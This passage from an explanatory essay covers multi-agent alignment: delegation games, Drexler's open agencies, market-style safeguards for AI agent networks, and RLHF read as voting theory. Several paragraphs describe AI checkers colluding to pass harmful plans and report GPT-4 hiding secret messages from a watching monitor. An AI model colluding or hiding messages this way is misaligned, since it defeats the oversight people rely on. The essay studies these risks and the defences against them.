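| **Agent 1 pumps lightly** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent 1 pumps heavily** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

A farm earns 1 more point by pumping heavily, whatever the other agent does. The only equilibrium is for both to pump heavily, so each farmer gets 1 point instead of 9, a loss equal to 80% of the difference between their worst and best possible results. Both agents score 1 for individual alignment and 1 for individual capability, but collective capability is 0 and collective alignment is about 0.22, using the size measure Sourbut and colleagues chose for their experiments.

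The loss can be even larger. If 9 is replaced with $10-d$ and 1 with $d$, where $d$ is a small positive number, the share lost becomes $1 - d/5$, which is 98% at $d = 0.1$. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100% even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable.

Giving the agents nearly the same goals is not enough either. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both want high numbers and differ only over the small bonus, so their collective alignment is about 0.92. But each gains by going just below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although they could have had 100 each. Sourbut and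 colleagues prove that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches 100%.

Even if every agent is aligned and capable and the group cooperates perfectly, the principals may not get the highest total value, because the agents may give them unequal weight. Suppose one plan is worth 6 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 3 to Ann and 4 to Ben. The second has the higher total, 7 against 6. But if Ann's agent counts everything double, the agents' totals are 12 and 10, so they choose the first. Ann's agent still has exactly her preferences, and the result is efficient, in that nobody can help Ben without hurting Ann, but the total is lower. Sourbut and colleagues therefore also require that the agents weight the principals in the right proportions.

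Their main theorem combines these sources of loss:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i\left(1-\mathrm{IA}^i\right) + r^*\Big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\Big] + R$$

The left side is how far the principals' average payoff $\hat w$ falls short of the best possible, $\hat w_\star$. The first term on the right covers agents that want the wrong things, where $\hat m^i$ is the strength of a principal's preferences and $K$ is a constant. In the square brackets, $w_0$ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium, $w_\epsilon$ is the same average when they make mistakes, and $w_\star$ is their best possible average. The brackets therefore cover individual mistakes and failures to cooperate. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' utilities into the principals', and $R$ covers unequal weights. For the two farms, every term is zero except the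 one for failed cooperation, which is $9 - 1 = 8$ and equals the farmers' loss.

Sourbut and colleagues' theorem shows that games exist with any combination of the four measures, but it does not show which combinations training tends to produce. Shulman could accept the theorem and still expect capable, aligned agents to be good at cooperating. In simulations of small random games, alignment also mattered more to the principals than capability did. The model does not let principals act, so it cannot represent Christiano's remedy, in which an agent goes back to its board and asks for help.

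In the farm example, an enforceable fine of 2 for heavy pumping would fix the problem. Pumping lightly would then be each farmer's best choice whatever the other did (9 against 8, or 0 against −1). Both agents would agree to the fine on their farmers' behalf, but it would work only if someone could measure the pumping and collect the money.

A delegation game also holds each agent's preferences fixed, and some researchers doubt that they would stay fixed. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir imagines an almost aligned agent that drifts out of alignment without being retrained, because it copies a more successful agent without noticing that the success comes from damaging the environment. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, argue more generally that an agent's alignment depends on the other agents it interacts with. They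 describe agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm that all want to deliver aid after an earthquake but disagree about who should get it first. Their argument relies mostly on research about human groups, which may not carry over to AI.

### Safety in numbers

Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, sees having many AI systems as a way to make AI safer rather than as a source of trouble. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he urged people to rethink how very capable AI was likely to arise in light of the systems that already existed. He has since proposed "open agencies", which divide work so that no single system does the whole job. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in steps that people can check. In an essay for *AI Prospects* in January 2025, he argued that people will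 need advanced AI to keep AI safe, but that they don't have to trust it.

The appeal is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that each of three checkers misses a harmful plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they collude to let it through, it always gets through, and three checkers are no better than none. (Checkers that share the same blind spots also do worse than the calculation suggests, even if they don't collude.)

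Drexler's scheme therefore depends on the systems not colluding. He thinks designers can prevent collusion by limiting what the systems can say to one another and giving them different architectures, training data and objectives. Sceptics reply that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate that the designers had not thought of, and would cooperate if that served them better than checking one another. Some people accept Drexler's argument for large and carefully designed groups but not for two unconstrained players, as in debate. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such schemes resist collusion.

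*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company filings, a third analyse them, and a fourth coordinate the work. Safety tests on each agent separately would not reveal what the network could do.

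Tomašev and colleagues propose to let such agents trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches worse. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. They suggest that such a system may be easier to govern than one very capable agent, because people can inspect transactions between agents more easily than one agent's internal workings.

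That advantage shrinks if the agents can hide what they are saying. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed secret messages inside ordinary text undetected 26% of the time, even though an equally capable model was watching. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for tools that detect collusion, for example by looking for circular trades or price fixing by supposedly independent agents. Researchers have begun to build audits for collusion, such as *Colosseum* (2026). The four layers also need to have mostly unrelated weaknesses, because a shared weakness could defeat several of them at once.

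The proposal partly supports each side. Tomašev and colleagues want protections for the whole group, but they also require every agent in it to be aligned individually, so their proposal still faces Christiano's problem. It also faces Critch's problem. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for a safety certificate. Someone would also have to build the controlled market. By default, according to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), agents would join the existing human economy with no barrier around them.

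### What evidence could settle

To find out whether a safety property composes, researchers have to test the agents alone, on the kinds of messages they would receive from one another, and then test them together. If the agents that cause trouble in a team also misbehave when tested alone, Christiano's diagnosis is right and the remedy is to fix the agents. If every agent passes and the team still fails, the fault lies in how they interact. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from reports of misbehaving teams, including recent incidents, unless somebody tested the members separately.

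A safety property that holds for single agents may carry over to a group only under certain conditions. The farms need an enforceable fine of more than 1, and Drexler's checkers need to be unable or unwilling to collude. Whether agents that wait for human approval when alone also wait in a group may depend on how much they lose by waiting. An experiment can vary such a condition and test whether the property appears and disappears where the theory predicts. Finding out whether real markets and companies meet the condition requires evidence from deployed systems.

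The hardest question is whether aligned agents can repair the failure themselves. Hammond and colleagues' account implies that, as models improve, miscoordination should fade while conflict and collusion may persist. Researchers could test this by repeating the shared-resource games with stronger models, each aligned with a different principal and able to consult that principal or propose a binding agreement. The resource should survive more often as the models improve if Shulman is right, but if Critch is right, it should keep collapsing wherever an agent that stops to consult falls behind one that doesn't.

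## Whether one reward model can represent many people

Defenders of single-single alignment treat the choice of a procedure $F$ for combining many people's wishes as a political question to settle before the engineering begins. In RLHF, developers usually choose $F$ without meaning to, because the formula they use to fit the reward model acts as a voting rule. This rule works well when people want the same thing and differ only by random error, but when they want different things, it can fail to choose an answer that most people prefer to every alternative.

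### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley–Terry model describes one judge who makes mistakes. She has a true score $r(x)$ for each answer $x$, but every time she looks at an answer she misjudges its score by a random amount. If her errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), she chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training maximises the probability of the whole dataset, known as its *likelihood*. If the data contain $n_{xy}$ choices of $x$ over $y$, all independent, this is

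$$L(r)=\prod_{x\neq y}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)^{n_{xy}}, \qquad \log L(r)=\sum_{x\neq y} n_{xy}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 people always choose A over B, and the other 40 always choose B. The best fit sets $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$ to 0.6, so A scores about 0.41 more than B. One person who chose A on 60 of 100 occasions would produce the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell whether people disagree with each other or one person is inconsistent.

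A model of a mixed population would give each person $i$ a weight $w_i$ and separate scores $r_i$, and would average the resulting probabilities:

$$P(x \succ y)=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(r_i(x)-r_i(y)\big)$$

With three or more answers, usually no single set of scores reproduces all of these averages, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that compromise is. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

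### The hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the other answers.

The proof is short. Assume that the data cover every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score it likes. At the best fit, a tiny change in $r(x)$ leaves $\log L$ unchanged, which requires

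$$\sum_{y\neq x}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\succ y)$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the model predicts for $x$, and the right side is the sum of its actual win rates. If we add ½ to each side to count $x$ against itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every answer. An answer with a higher sum of actual win rates must therefore have a higher score.

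Now suppose that 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. If C's reward is set to 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. These rewards predict that 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same preferences in an example with five people choosing among three colours.

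The next stage of training can magnify a small gap like this one. Training on the standard RLHF objective multiplies the model's odds of giving B rather than A by $e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds by about 21.

Removing C from the data reverses the result. A then wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%, so A gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The outcome also depends on how often C appears. If developers draw both answers in each comparison at random from a pool, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

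This matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. A pool might contain a dozen paraphrases of C simply because the model tends to write that way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues' (2026) survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes a fix that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Its guarantee depends on the measure of similarity, which the designer has to choose.

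Halpern and colleagues also note that many prominent projects replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This preprocessing step changes the voting rule to one called Copeland, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison. This is presumably because the data then contain no split votes to average.

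B may be the right winner. Nobody ranks it last, and Borda counts tend to favour answers that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. If A's supporters hardly care whether they get A or B, and B's supporters detest A, B is better on average. But the comparisons don't record how much anybody cares, so B would also have won if A's supporters had cared a great deal and B's supporters hardly at all.

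### When one reward is enough

RLHF extends cleanly from one person to many if everyone has the same underlying scores, those scores stay the same over time, and people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these conditions, adding people just adds more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. People's utilities for each answer may differ, as long as the differences behave like identical random noise: independent from one answer to the next, with the same spread for every answer, and not of an unusual shape. The fitted reward then ranks answers by their average utility. Whether a summary is accurate or a program works probably comes close to meeting this condition, since most disagreements on such questions are mistakes. (A model can fail in other ways on those tasks, of course, for instance by exploiting errors in the reward model.)

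The condition fails when some answers divide people more than others. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks its users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from reading about grants they can't get, while 20% are poor and gain 10. Mentioning the grants gains users 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

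Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that cannot see the hidden context can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. In the grant example, the 80–20 split would be the same if the poorer students gained only a tenth of a point.

### Arrow's theorem and weaker demands

Developers could switch to another voting rule, but every rule has some defect of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few modest demands on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) restates for AI:

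- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all four demands make one person a dictator, whose ranking always prevails. The Borda count breaks the last demand, as the effect of removing C shows. Majority voting on each pair breaks the second. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

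*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen showed that a rule that works for any combination of preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private matters.

An AI system may still be able to serve many people despite these theorems. The theorems cover every conceivable population, but the people in a real one may agree enough to avoid the problem. Arrow's theorem is also about rankings, so it does not rule out a method that measures how strongly people hold their preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that majority cycles are close to certain in a random-preference model by Liu and colleagues, but real preferences are not random, and how often they form cycles has to be measured.

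In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) therefore asked for much less than Arrow did and looked at two requirements. *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rewards follow that ranking. In the example above, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted rewards put B first, so RLHF fails the second requirement. It meets the first as long as every answer can have its own score.

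Real reward models can't score each answer separately, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such model, a *linear* one, which computes an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting this model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or any of a broad family of similar formulas, can violate both requirements.

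In their counterexample, two camps disagree about almost everything but agree on which of two nearly identical answers is better. The weights are fitted to all the comparisons at once, and the disputed ones affect the fit far more than the small difference between those two answers. The weights that fit best overall therefore rank the two answers in the opposite order from the one both camps prefer.

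A more flexible reward model can still violate Pareto optimality. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. But the polynomial construction needs more answers as the degree rises (8 for degree 2, and 112 for degree 10). The result also doesn't show that a large network will make such mistakes on a typical dataset. Pareto optimality only applies when all annotators agree, which is rare when there are many of them. The result is therefore mainly a warning that the formula doesn't guarantee even the least controversial property.

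Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear models that meets both requirements. It starts from the Copeland ranking, rules out any order that contradicts a unanimous preference, and fills each place with the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can put there. The rule requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, which developers would have to estimate from samples. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual training method and changed the data. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the answers in each pair differ by the same amount, a linear reward becomes Pareto optimal, though it can still go against the majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data.

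### How much welfare RLHF can lose

A method can break an axiom and still leave people nearly as well off as they could be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable average utility.

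In their model, each person has their own utility function $u$, which gives every answer a value between 0 and 1. The person chooses $x$ over $y$ with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\lambda(u(x)-u(y)))$. The parameter written here as $\lambda$ sets how reliable the choices are. When $\lambda$ is large, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

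Some loss is unavoidable. Take $\lambda = 5$, and suppose that 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 99% value the special answer at 0 and each of the rest at about 0.004. The special answer's average value is 0.01, about two and a half times that of any other. But every comparison comes out 50–50, because the few enthusiasts exactly offset the many people with a faint preference the other way. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special. In general, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

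$$D(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

An alternative to RLHF reaches this limit. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed to skip the scores and train the model against rival versions of itself. If $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, then Nash learning looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

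This is an equilibrium strategy in a game between two policies. If one answer beats every rival by a majority, the model always gives that answer, so it gives A in the example with A, B and C. If the majorities form a cycle, as with the three equal groups, it gives each answer a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues' proof uses the fact that a policy of this kind at least ties with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy that ties with that one can't have a much lower average utility, unless $\lambda$ is so large that the comparisons contain little information about how strongly people feel.

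The table compares the guarantees when the trained model may move as far as it likes from its starting point.

| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing the better answer when the gap in value is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion may be lower than its bound, but it is always higher than Nash learning's, and at least about twice as high for large $\lambda$.

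In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under such a limit, but RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\lambda$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer $c$, so the reward model scores $c$ about right but ranks two rarer answers, $a$ and $b$, in the wrong order. The starting model almost never produces $c$, and the limit prevents training from making $c$ common. Training therefore mainly affects the balance between $a$ and $b$, and it favors the one that only a tiny minority likes.

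The example needs a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model tends to give. Developers often have people compare answers from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. These are all worst-case figures, so they don't predict the loss for a typical chatbot.

Nash learning also has drawbacks. It needs a model that predicts the outcome of any comparison, and training against an opponent that keeps changing is more complicated than maximizing a fixed score. It can also disregard what minorities prefer. With only two possible answers, it always gives the majority's choice, so the college chatbot would still leave out the grants. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size instead, but its rule violates majority consistency at every finite setting of its main parameter.

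### Annotators who misreport

Everything so far assumes that people report their preferences honestly. In the example with A, B and C, A's supporters could do better by lying. If they all said that they ranked C above B, B's sum would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, and A would win with 1.2. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for methods that estimate each labeller's reward separately and maximise the total. Suppose that one labeller cares only about detail and another only about brevity. Answer $a$ provides ½ of each, and answer $b$ provides ¾ of detail and no brevity. If both labellers are honest, $a$ wins by 1 to ¾. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes detail, the apparent total for $a$ falls to ½, so $b$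 wins and she gets ¾ instead of ½. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can reduce the group's average welfare from its maximum to almost nothing by exaggerating her feelings about a feature that nobody really cares about.

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when a voting rule always picks a single winner and any of three or more options can win, it is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator, whose preferences alone decide the winner. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version that also allows rules which choose between two fixed options. Neither kind of rule serves a group well, because the dictator may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two fixed options may be worthless to everybody. The researchers conclude that with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof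 method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. For 40 contractors, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues employed, that is 2.5%.

That price is for ruling out every possible gain from lying, whatever people's preferences are. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a much cheaper method that makes the possible gain small. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature and takes the median for each feature, so that one person's exaggeration has little effect. The method then chooses the policy that does best on a cautious reading of the data. Its guarantee requires rewards to be linear in known features, and policies that can vary each feature independently of the rest. The shortfall in welfare is roughly proportional to

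$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. The second term stays small only if $n$ grows faster than $k^2$, so doubling the number of labellers means more than quadrupling the work each of them does.

How much dishonest feedback matters depends on who gives it. A contractor paid by the hour may not care what the finished model does. Users who rate a product they rely on, or activists who want the model to take their side, have more reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues found a similar incentive in assistance games with several principals.

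### Repairs and their costs

Much of the difficulty comes from collecting only one anonymous comparison from each person. If half of them prefer one answer and half prefer the other, the data can't show whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under different assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough. Both approaches take more of annotators' time, and the second requires developers to record who made each comparison.

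Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fixing this with a *distributional* reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range means people probably disagree about the answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture gave the harmful reply a higher score on 25% of a set of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that scored each reply by the bottom of its range did so on 13%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

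The hidden disagreement in that test was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people with different values. Caution also seems more appropriate for dangerous requests than for matters of taste. A model that avoids whatever anyone might dislike would probably avoid mentioning Pell Grants too.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can align a model with diverse preferences, and fits a separate reward model for each group. It then trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst:

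$$\max_\pi\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]$$

(The full objective also includes the drift penalty.) The method protects minorities, but it can impose a large loss on nearly everyone for a small gain to one group. Developers also have to decide which groups count and how to compare their scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that the method is not strategyproof.

Sometimes a compromise is unnecessary because a model can give different people different answers. Suppose half of users want a short reply and half want a long one. A policy that treats all users the same satisfies half of them on average, but one that uses information about which group each user belongs to satisfies them all. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a version of Nash learning that uses information about each user's groups, which may overlap.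 It matches the best possible worst-case guarantee in every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit on training allows the model to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison from each person's ratings, then used the ratings to measure how well the learned policies served six overlapping groups. For the worst-off group, the distortion was 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the methods that learned one policy for everybody left their worst-off group further from its best option than random choice did. In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The distortion was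 1.07 for the group-based method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice.

Four coffees vary far less than the things a chatbot can say, and Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The method also needs to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. Above all, it works only where people can have different outcomes. A city needs a single traffic plan, for example, and a company that wants the same rule about medical advice for every user still has to choose that rule.

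### Developers as the one principal

Developers reply that in RLHF, the company writes guidelines for how its model should behave, and annotators apply them rather than vote for what they themselves prefer. On this view, the company is the only principal, and the annotators are overseers whose own wishes don't matter. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misread the guidelines, so it makes sense to treat the disagreement as noise.

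The reply is sound wherever the guidelines determine the correct answer. Annotators' mistakes may then be close to the random errors that RLHF handles well, and the company can catch dishonest annotators by comparing their labels with known correct answers. Developers can also check whether disagreement is noise by showing the same annotators the same comparisons again. Random errors should mostly change between rounds, whereas disagreements caused by different values or different readings of the guidelines should recur.

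But guidelines usually contain several principles that conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that ranks answers by, for example, helpfulness or harmlessness. Pareto optimality can fail with only two principles, so a reward model can prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. This failure is more relevant here than among thousands of annotators, because so few voters often agree unanimously. The jailbreak results have a similar cause, because a single reward model had to combine helpfulness and harmlessness without information about which one each annotator had judged. To avoid this, the company has to specify how to trade off its principles and check that the fitted reward makes those trade-offs. Halpern and colleagues add that whoever writes a constitution has already aggregated principles.

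Treating the company as the principal also changes what counts as success for RLHF. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned for some people, because it pursues one group's goals at the expense of another's. If the college chatbot's owner doesn't want it to mention grants, a chatbot that leaves them out is aligned with its owner but no better for the low-income students.

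## How one agent can serve several principals

A reward model combines people's preferences before deployment. A deployed agent with several users, such as an assistant shared by a family or an office, has to keep combining them as it works. It must infer what each person wants from their behavior and decide whose instructions to follow when they conflict.

### From teaching to lobbying

In an assistance game with one person, the human and the robot receive the same payoff, so she never gains by misleading it. She may still behave unnaturally to teach the robot what she wants, like the paperclip maker who makes her first two items mostly to inform it. Fickinger and colleagues studied a robot that maximises the sum of several people's rewards while each person cares only about her own. The best outcome for the group may then be poor for one person, who may gain if the robot misunderstands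 what she likes.

Take an invented thermostat that learns by averaging the temperatures people choose. Ann wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so if both are honest they get 22. If Ben sets it to 28 while it is learning, they get 24. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same trick works against *feature matching*, a common way for robots to learn from demonstrations. The robot describes each demonstration by a list of features, such as the time spent in each kind of place, and then acts so that its own features match the average. If there are $N$ demonstrators and one of them wants the average to be $f^*$, she should aim to demonstrate

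$$N f^* - \sum_{\text{others}} f_j$$

For Ben, this is $2 \times 24 - 20 = 28$. A person can't always produce the ideal false demonstration, but a computer can quickly find the closest feasible one, so nobody can count on lying being too hard to work out. In a test on a small grid, one simulated person did best by being honest when her partner liked something she also liked, and by exaggerating when her partner liked something she didn't care about.

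Switching to a different learning method doesn't remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a version of Gibbard's voting theorem that also covers randomized methods. If people care about their demonstrations only for their influence on the robot, every strategyproof method is a lottery over methods that each either let one person choose or allow only two outcomes.

Even completely honest choices may not give a robot enough information to serve a group well. Fickinger and colleagues also studied a *bandit* setting, in which people choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options. Each person knows what every option is worth to her, but the robot sees only what she picks. If there is one person and she always picks her favourite, the robot can copy her and lose nothing. With two people, three options might be worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle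 option has the highest total value, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person picks it. A robot that learns only people's favourites cannot tell that the middle option is better, so the group's total loss grows each time the robot acts.

### Demonstrations with consequences

Gibbard's theorem applies when a false message costs nothing, but demonstrations can have costs of their own. Someone who drives a shared robot to the wrong shelf ends up with the wrong goods. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from what they do themselves. Person $i$ then maximises

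$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\right]$$

where $\tau_i$ is her demonstration, $\tau_{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, and $\beta$ is how much she cares about the first relative to the second. If the robot's actions can be worth at most $V$ to her, and any departure from her best demonstration costs at least $\gamma$, she does best to be honest whenever $\beta > V/\gamma$. With $V = 10$ and $\gamma = 2$, her own part has to count more than five times as much as the robot's.

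Weaker consequences also help keep voters honest. For example, three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two have voted for her second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice instead gets her 0.4, a gain of about 0.07. But if she must live once with the option she votes for, and cares about this as much as about the result, she would also lose 0.1 by lying, so she votes honestly. Across all possible sets of values that add up to 1, the share of people who could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

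Repetition can raise the cost further. In one version of the bandit setting, each person operates the robot $T$ times, and the robot then makes a single choice, counting each person's most frequent pick as her vote. To change her vote, she has to pick something worse at least half the time. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy if

$$T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is a ceiling on what anyone's favourite is worth and $\varepsilon$ is a floor on the gap between a favourite and the next best option. For the two people with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, seven rounds are enough. Nobody is a dictator, and any of the three options can win.

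This vote still ignores the compromise that nobody ranks first. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a method that carries out a person's choice only the first time she makes it. Impatient people then choose options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot picks at random, favouring options that people ranked highly. The method's worst-case guarantee is loose. With $m$ options, its average total is at least the best possible total divided by $\sqrt{m \log m}$, up to a constant factor. In the two-person example, the method picks the compromise no more than a third of the time.

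Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that pranksters trained in less than 24 hours to make racist remarks. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for sending offensive messages.

The condition is hardest to meet for the agents that matter most. The more often a robot acts after it has learned, the less people care about their own demonstrations by comparison. In the paperclip example, the person made two items and her robot made 90. When an agent does nearly all the work, everyone it serves has a strong reason to exaggerate their preferences. Contractors who are paid to compare answers aren't affected by those answers, so collegiality offers no protection against exaggeration in their case.

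### Principals who expect different things

Even if every principal is honest, the agent needs a rule for trading off their interests. A theorem by John Harsanyi suggests a simple one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy raises one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. If two principals agree about how likely every outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their utilities and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed weights.

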